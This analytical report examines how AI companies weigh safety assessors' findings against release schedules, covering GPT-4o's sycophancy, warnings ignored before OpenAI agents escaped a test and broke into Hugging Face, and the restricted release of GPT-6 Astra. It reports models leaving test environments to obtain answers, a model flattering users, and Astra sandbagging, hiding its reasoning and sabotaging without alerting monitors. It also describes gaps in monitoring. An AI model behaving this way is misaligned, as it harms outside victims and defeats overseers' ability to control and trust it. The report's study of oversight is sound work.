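| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Safety tests | Concentrated on malicious users, with no test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

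The company had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the trial had responded well. A week later it said the decision had been "the wrong call".

The testers were at a disadvantage because they had only a feeling to set against the other side's numbers, and none of them had explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. But nobody had made it a test that a model had to pass before release. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had therefore defined the risk and was in a position to accept it,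 but had not measured it.

The numbers were also less independent than they looked, because OpenAI used people's approval both to train the model and to help decide whether to release it. A model that has learned to please its users will do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased, so the fault helped produce the evidence for release. The expert testers were the only people judging the model's conversations by a different standard.

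Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the experts' "vibe checks". That is fair, but a company can't cancel every update that makes somebody uneasy. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and experienced testers could probably have found something odd in any of them. A vague warning is a good reason to investigate further. In two more days, OpenAI could have given the model a few hundred bad plans to comment on and counted how often it praised them, so that the testers had quantitative evidence too.

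OpenAI noticed the problem soon after the release. By Sunday, April 27, the model's behaviour clearly fell short of the company's expectations, so staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company also promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly and user trials looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and explain the known limitations of small updates as well as big ones.

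The first promise matters most, because a tester's judgement can now count even when the numbers are good. But OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout and doesn't identify who made the decision in April. Outsiders can't tell whether that person was also responsible for ChatGPT's growth or would judge the next warning.

This was one of the mildest overrides, since the testers expressed unease but apparently didn't recommend stopping the release. That probably helps explain why it is also the most openly documented. It is much easier for a company to admit that it missed a vague warning about a problem it fixed within days than to admit that an executive read a clear recommendation to stop and ignored it.

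### Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

In a more serious case, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, warning that it wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. The New York Times saw the messages, and its report also appears in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

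Later warnings came from the models' own behaviour. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI admitted, in a technical report published in August, that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue.

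The executives' reply is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that a release date took priority over a safety warning. They also seem to have treated the tests only as a step to finish before the product could ship, and overlooked that the tests themselves had become dangerous. A model that can attack computer networks may do so while it is being tested for that ability.

The report doesn't describe the two employees' jobs, so it's unclear whether this was an override in the full sense. It was if OpenAI had assigned them to assess security, because the executives would then have rejected the advice of their own assessors. Otherwise, the executives ignored worried colleagues, which would be just as bad for Hugging Face but weaker evidence about whether separating the roles works.

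杨 (2026) reports in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* that employees also said OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made most of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Deciding how closely to watch a test may look too routine for OpenAI's formal release process, even though a mistake can do a lot of damage. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but recognised that it needed to improve faster.

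### Going around the joint safety board

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review by the board before a model's first release or its use in another product. The arrangement was unusually strong on paper, because each company's staff could check the other's plans. Two disputes raise doubts about whether executives always respected it.

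In November 2022 Microsoft publicly tested an early version of its Bing chatbot in India. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, the test used GPT-4 and did not have the joint board's approval. Altman did not tell OpenAI's own board of directors about the test. That winter he told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

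Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that users there complained about Bing Chat while Microsoft was testing it. Microsoft launched it more widely the following February. It soon behaved so strangely in long conversations that Microsoft limited each one to five turns. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the Indian test or what the company had learned from it.

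A review before the test might have missed these problems, since they appeared mainly in long conversations with the chatbot. But a properly informed safety board could have examined the complaints from India before the wider launch. Skipping one review can therefore weaken the next, because the reviewers may not know that useful evidence exists.

Hagey's sources for this account were insiders, some of whom had fallen out with Altman by the time OpenAI's directors tried to remove him in 2023. Their version fits Toner's public complaint, quoted in Fortune (2024), that Altman misinformed the directors about safety. But Toner was one of those directors, so her complaint is not independent confirmation.

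The evidence is better for the second dispute, over GPT-4 Turbo, because it includes sworn testimony. In a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

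Accounts of what happened next conflict. The news aggregator tokenfeed reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure that the model went through the board anyway. But according to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Molo put this to an expert on nonprofit boards, whose role was to explain what the claim would mean if true, not to confirm it.

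Murati's version is more credible than Molo's because she was there and testified under oath, while Molo was arguing for a client. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, but the verdict doesn't settle the matter. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) describes the case as being about OpenAI's shift away from its original structure.

If Murati is right, this was an attempt to skip a review, and it failed because a second executive checked a claim with the person who had supposedly made it. No rule seems to have required that check. A company could easily require the lawyer who grants an exemption to send it directly to the safety board in writing.

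### One week to test GPT-4o

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, its first big opportunity to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Its leaders had already chosen the launch date, and the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Testers squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week, and three people familiar with the work told The Washington Post that some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said, according to the Sun Journal's version of the report.

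OpenAI disputed part of this. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and said OpenAI would allow more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". He added that the team had told itself afterwards not to do it that way again.

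The preparedness team had planned for the short schedule. In April its representative agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. The team also rehearsed for several weeks and arranged for human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

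The fallback was a good idea because a tester who found a danger would not have had to ask the company to cancel the launch. But it could help only if a week of testing was likely to reveal an existing danger, and one tester of the earlier GPT-4 had said that some of that model's dangerous abilities emerged only after two months.

A rough calculation shows how little a short test may reveal. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that testers have a 12% chance of finding in any given week. They would find it within one week 12% of the time and within 26 weeks about 96% of the time. If they initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model had this ability, a week without finding it would lower their estimate only to 18%, while 26 weeks would lower it to less than 1%. Real testers find the obvious dangers first, so their first week would reveal more than this, but a rushed test is most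 likely to miss the subtle dangers.

Nobody at OpenAI rejected a finding, and staff had expected the model to pass. The company could truthfully say that it had completed its tests. Squeezing is harder to detect than the other kinds of override because there is no written recommendation or missing approval for a journalist or a court to find. An outsider would have to know how long the tests should have taken, and OpenAI's framework did not specify this.

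### Similar cases that were not overrides

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules that had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Executives did not need to overrule these reviewers, because the reviewers themselves had set the wrong limits, and deferring to them would not have prevented the problem.

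Google apparently broke promises it had made to the US government and at international summits when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025). But the missing report isn't evidence that anyone at Google DeepMind had objected to the release.

At Anthropic, the closest cases to an override involve changes to rules and disputes over ratings. The company weakened a security requirement eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. In August 2026, its senior staff disagreed about how to rate the risk of misalignment, and Anthropic settled on the more worrying of the two ratings. An override would normally favor the less worrying one.

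Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention than either. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that his letter received more than 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators together behind a bill. Coxon had worked on the first stage of training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, not on assessing their risks, so his warning could be correct and important without being evidence that executives had overruled an assessor.

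The clearest public finding about a model from Elon Musk's company xAI came from one of its business partners. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), citing The Verge, reports that Microsoft tested Grok 4 in the summer of 2025 and offered it only to selected customers after "ugly" results. Microsoft followed its own testers' findings, which is the opposite of an override. The episode doesn't show what xAI's testers had told their managers.

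### Why so many of the cases involve OpenAI

Five of the six cases in the first table involve OpenAI's models. OpenAI may override its assessors more often than other companies do, but outsiders also have many more ways to find out when it does. Its directors fell out with its chief executive, former executives had to testify in a co-founder's lawsuit, and many of its safety staff have left and spoken publicly. It has also published detailed accounts of two of its own failures.

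An open letter from June 2024 illustrates the imbalance. Its 13 signatories asked AI companies to protect employees who warn the public about risks. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, according to VentureBeat. The other two had ties to Google DeepMind, and one of them had previously worked at Anthropic.

The number of known cases can depend heavily on how likely each case is to become public. Suppose two companies each override their assessors four times. Each case has a 50% chance of becoming public at the first company and a 5% chance at the second. On average, the public will learn of two cases at the first company, and there is an 81% chance (0.95^4) that it will learn of none at the second. Anyone comparing the companies by known cases would wrongly conclude that the second was much safer.

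The lack of similar cases at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence in its favour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. A better culture should produce fewer overrides, but it might also produce fewer leaks, because employees who trust their managers are less likely to call a journalist. That could change now that Anthropic is a listed company and, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, is losing some of the allies who helped build it.

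OpenAI may also become harder to observe after it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said that OpenAI gave its reason only verbally. Another, Jasmine Wang, warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who are afraid to talk will reveal fewer overrides. A future drop in reported cases at OpenAI could therefore mean that executives were listening to their assessors more or that staff had stopped speaking to outsiders.

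### Why most of them concern everyday harms

The cases in this section involve Bard's false statements, Bing's strange conversations and ChatGPT's flattery, while safety frameworks mostly cover biological weapons and escaping models. One reason we know about these cases is that everyday harms are visible. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, so its new personality was obvious within days. By contrast, if executives released a model despite a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, probably nothing would happen, and the assessor who had objected would look mistaken.

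Companies have also given less power to the people who test everyday behaviour than to those who test for severe risks. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its process for the severe risks it tracks. A tester who thought the model was slightly off had no threshold to cite. The people testing for severe risks did have thresholds, but until the middle of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly judged their models to be below the levels that required much stronger safeguards, so executives had little reason to overrule findings that already allowed them to launch.

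That is changing as models reach those levels, and the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in may be an early example. They concerned a severe risk, but an attack on a real company followed. Without a victim, OpenAI would have had much less reason to publish a technical report, and the employees' emails might never have reached a newspaper.

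## When has a risk finding delayed or limited a release?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. It also found that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, so it delayed the launch and restricted what most customers could do with it. OpenAI documented the slowdown in unusual detail, but the accident and the finding came so close together that it is hard to tell how much OpenAI would have done in response to the finding alone.

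### From the break-in to the release of Astra

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when they escaped from the test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which some customers were already using. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release and has since deactivated, as Fortune (2026) reports.

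| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 21 | Disclosed its part in the break-in and said that new controls were slowing its research |
| August 7 | Said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| August 18 | Reported the two-week pause, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and said it would revise the Preparedness Framework |
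| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Judged that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra with restrictions |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) set out the company's doubts about Astra and said it had reached its conclusion only the night before. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company intended to release. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety.

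OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company paused the training after the incident to make its systems more secure. The incident therefore explains the two-week pause better than Astra's test results do. The test results led to further steps, such as monitoring Astra whenever it used tools.

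Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August under the new controls. OpenAI also restarted its largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

### How clear was the evidence?

The tests left some room for disagreement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company's experts told Astra to find a way to attack a widely used browser, without further advice. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts later realised that they had given it a version of the browser without some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the public version. In a similar experiment, it defeated an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

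Irregular, an outside security firm, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A model can reach the Critical threshold by attacking "many" well-defended critical systems without human help. An executive who wanted to launch sooner could have cited Irregular's results and argued that one browser and one operating system were not "many". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, even though that meant more work and a later launch. It had also acted on August 7, when it could say only that it couldn't rule the danger out. In the cases where executives overrode their assessors, they usually treated a lack of firm evidence as a reason to go ahead.

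### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It had published examples of suitable safeguards and ways to test each one for High models, the level below, but nothing equivalent for Critical models.

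OpenAI specified the missing safeguards in stages. On August 7 it listed isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, better protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. On August 18 it added more exact requirements, such as that no single security failure should be enough to let a model reach the internet. On September 1 it said the safeguards as a whole had to prevent malicious users from using Astra to attack well-defended systems, and had to catch and contain harmful actions that Astra took by itself.

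Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on August 7, OpenAI at best kept the promise loosely, because some development continued while the company was working out what the promise required. If the duty began only when OpenAI decided that Astra had met the threshold, the promise may never have required a halt, because the company had already described its safeguards by then. The second reading is closer to the promise's wording, but it lets developers delay a halt for as long as they call their evidence preliminary.

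The word "specified" weakens the promise further, because a developer could resume work after only writing a list of controls and calling it a Critical standard. OpenAI did far more, keeping many projects paused until they met the new controls. But it wrote the standard while trying to meet it, then judged for itself whether it had succeeded. On September 1, for instance, OpenAI reported that Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not say what refusal rate would have been too low.

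OpenAI released Astra without first updating the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on August 18 that the rewrite was under way. On September 28, the company was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The announcements from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page include no new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes the company's safeguards from research to release but does not replace the framework. OpenAI's published rule for Critical models therefore stayed in place for at least two months after the launch, although the company had expected to replace it before it had any such models.

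### Who approved the release?

OpenAI followed its usual process. Staff wrote a report on Astra's safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI did not say whether the CEO or a delegate made that decision.

The role of the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is less clear. In its July statement about the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said that it was regularly briefing the SSC on the new security controls and their effects, and promised to go over the incident with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group after finishing its review. But OpenAI did not mention the SSC in its safety posts about Astra on August 7, August 18, September 1 or September 3. The SSC can stop a release, so the first Critical model was an obvious occasion for it to publish an opinion, but outsiders don't know whether it formed one.

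The Astra case is therefore good evidence that a risk finding can persuade OpenAI's executives, even in the weeks after the disputed changes to the Preparedness team. The case doesn't show whether anyone could have overruled them if they had disagreed with the finding.

### A narrow restriction and an awkward finding

OpenAI limited Astra's most dangerous uses without withholding the rest of the model. Most customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking tasks. Security staff use working demonstrations of attacks to check how serious a flaw is, and in one set of tests this version completed 2.4% of requests to write one. Astra completed 92% with the access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for such work.

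This probably made the finding easier to accept. Most customers don't want to break into computers, so OpenAI could act on the finding and still sell the model for nearly everything else. A company can't isolate a problem as easily when it affects everything the model does.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this did not stop the release. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal anything incriminating there. When testers told it to, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. Yet the release depended partly on monitors that read this reasoning.

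OpenAI replied that these failures came mainly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade the monitors. Without that instruction, Astra seemed to behave better than its predecessor. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but the monitoring failures weaken the evidence, because good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if a model can hide bad behaviour. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests did not prove the model would be reliable in other settings.

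The monitors also had gaps. For some requests through OpenAI's API, they could send an alert but could not connect the steps of a task or pause it automatically. OpenAI acknowledged that harmful actions could happen before the monitor intervened. Its leaders accepted these risks and published them, which is much better than leaving customers to find out.

### Earlier decisions at Anthropic and Google

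Anthropic had limited two earlier models because of what they might be able to do. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer rule out, as it had for previous models, that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that it did. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 while planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic chose to apply the new safeguards first and keep studying the model, rather than keep the old ones while it ran longer trials.

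Unlike OpenAI in 2026, Anthropic already had a written standard to apply, although it had loosened the part about theft by insiders eight days earlier. There is no public evidence that the finding delayed the launch, but it did change the terms of the release. Anthropic added filters for weapons-related requests and better protection for the model's weights. An earlier version of the filters that Anthropic tested had increased the cost of running a model by about 24%.

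In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The model was extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to selected companies and other organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. In June Anthropic released a safer version, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

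No threshold in Anthropic's policy covers hacking, so the company's executives restricted Mythos Preview without a rule requiring it. That speaks well of their judgement and shows how much a developer's list of thresholds can miss. But a voluntary restriction has no conditions for ending it, so the executives could have lifted this one the following week without breaking any promise. With Opus 4, by contrast, Anthropic would have had to explain why the threshold no longer mattered.

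Google's nearest equivalents are two decisions, neither of which is known to have delayed a launch. In August 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards after deciding that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction. It also offers a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash with looser limits on hacking tasks only to vetted defenders, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Futurum, an analyst firm, concludes that all three companies independently decided to keep their strongest hacking tools from general release. The decisions were probably not independent, because Anthropic had set a very public example in April.

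### Could something else explain the delays?

A company might call a model dangerous when it actually lacks the computing power to offer the model to everyone. This explanation fits Mythos Preview fairly well, because Anthropic excluded almost all customers, whatever they wanted to do with the model. It doesn't fit Astra, because OpenAI offered that model widely, restricted only certain tasks, and used additional computing power to monitor it.

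Publicity is a harder explanation to dismiss, since a company that calls its model too dangerous is also advertising how capable it is. OpenAI also gave the news about Astra to Axios first. But it published Irregular's finding that Astra had failed against fully hardened targets, which made the model look less capable. An announcement would also have been enough for publicity, without a costly pause. Outsiders can't confirm how much work OpenAI paused, though, because nearly all the evidence comes from the company.

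OpenAI also had reason to fear government intervention, which may have strongly influenced its voluntary decision to delay Astra. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and officials were briefing companies on a new testing framework the same week that OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay the release. Lawmakers were also promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

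Fear of liability could have had a similar effect. OpenAI's models had just damaged another company. If Astra had done the same after OpenAI's own staff had judged it more capable, OpenAI would have struggled to defend itself in court.

The last two explanations depend on the finding, so they don't really compete with it. A written warning makes it riskier for an executive to go ahead with a release, whether the executive is thinking about public safety, a regulator or a lawsuit. This is a good reason to make assessors put their conclusions in writing.

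In August, OpenAI held up its largest training run to improve monitoring. Months earlier, its executives had put release dates ahead of two employees' warnings about the same kind of monitoring. By August the company had a formal threshold to cite, which the employees had lacked. The break-in is the most serious rival explanation for the change. It had a victim, and OpenAI had already paused some of its work before reaching its conclusion about Astra. Nobody can say whether a test result alone would have been enough to delay the training run.

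### What did the delay cost?

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it published no total. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. Forlini cites experts who thought the computing used to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the safeguards could interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. They would also prevent some businesses and government agencies from using Astra to find weaknesses in their own systems.

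The length of the delay is hard to measure because OpenAI had not announced a launch date. Astra came out 27 days after the first public warning. The delay was two weeks if OpenAI had planned to launch on August 20, and more than a month if it had planned to launch in late July. A developer that wants credit for a delay could record its planned date with an outside body in advance.

There is little sign that rivals gained much. OpenAI was still launching products, and by the end of September it had added two more GPT-6 models and a line of always-on agents to Astra's system card. Its competitors also had problems. Anthropic had found that its models had broken into real systems during tests, and Meta had disclosed a similar incident in August. A delay of a few weeks is much easier to accept when competitors are dealing with the same problem. None of these cases shows what a company would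 do if a finding delayed its release by six months while its rivals kept releasing theirs.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that companies and countries needed tools for coordinating this kind of slowdown. Such tools would make it easier for a company to act on a finding, because it would have less reason to fear that others would overtake it while it paused.

### Accepting risk without releasing anything

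OpenAI was never going to decide whether to release the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, because it had built the model for research. If a company considers residual risk only before a launch, nobody has to accept the risk of running a model like this one, even though it can harm people outside the company.

Testing a model can be more dangerous than releasing it, because testers remove its safeguards and give it difficult targets. OpenAI later concluded from further tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Someone therefore has to accept the risk of testing, and that person should not be a tester who is trying to finish before a launch.

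Small risks also add up when agents work all day. If a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day for its own research, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a serious break-in, it should expect three or four break-ins a year from 36.5 million tasks. No executive would knowingly accept this in writing. But without a rule for internal use, nobody has to calculate the total, and each team sees only its own tiny share of the risk.

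OpenAI's 2025 framework covered important agents that only staff could use. It also required a model rated High for hacking to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. In practice, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal agents and its biggest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools.

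OpenAI's new procedures make it easier to stop work. The company wants its monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. According to David Robinson, work continued for two and a half hours after an alarm during an earlier training run.

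The important change in the new rule is that work stops when nobody is sure, and the people on call don't have to persuade an executive first. This gives them a small part of the power to refuse a risk. An hour is still a long time for an agent that works much faster than a person, so the rule depends on isolation to limit the damage in the meantime.

OpenAI also introduced a check before its staff can use a new model widely. Astra models had to pass an alignment test and then go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them more broadly as coding agents. In September, a month after restarting its own largest run, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases for training an "aspirational north star", so a finished standard may not come soon.

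A company could also respond to a worrying finding by keeping a model for internal use only. That prevents the public from misusing the model, but it doesn't prevent the model from escaping a test, sabotaging its successors or being stolen. It also removes some of the outside checks that come with a launch, such as the public summary of risk assessments that California requires. A company could use an unreleased model every day to build the next one without ever having to explain publicly why it considered that risk acceptable.
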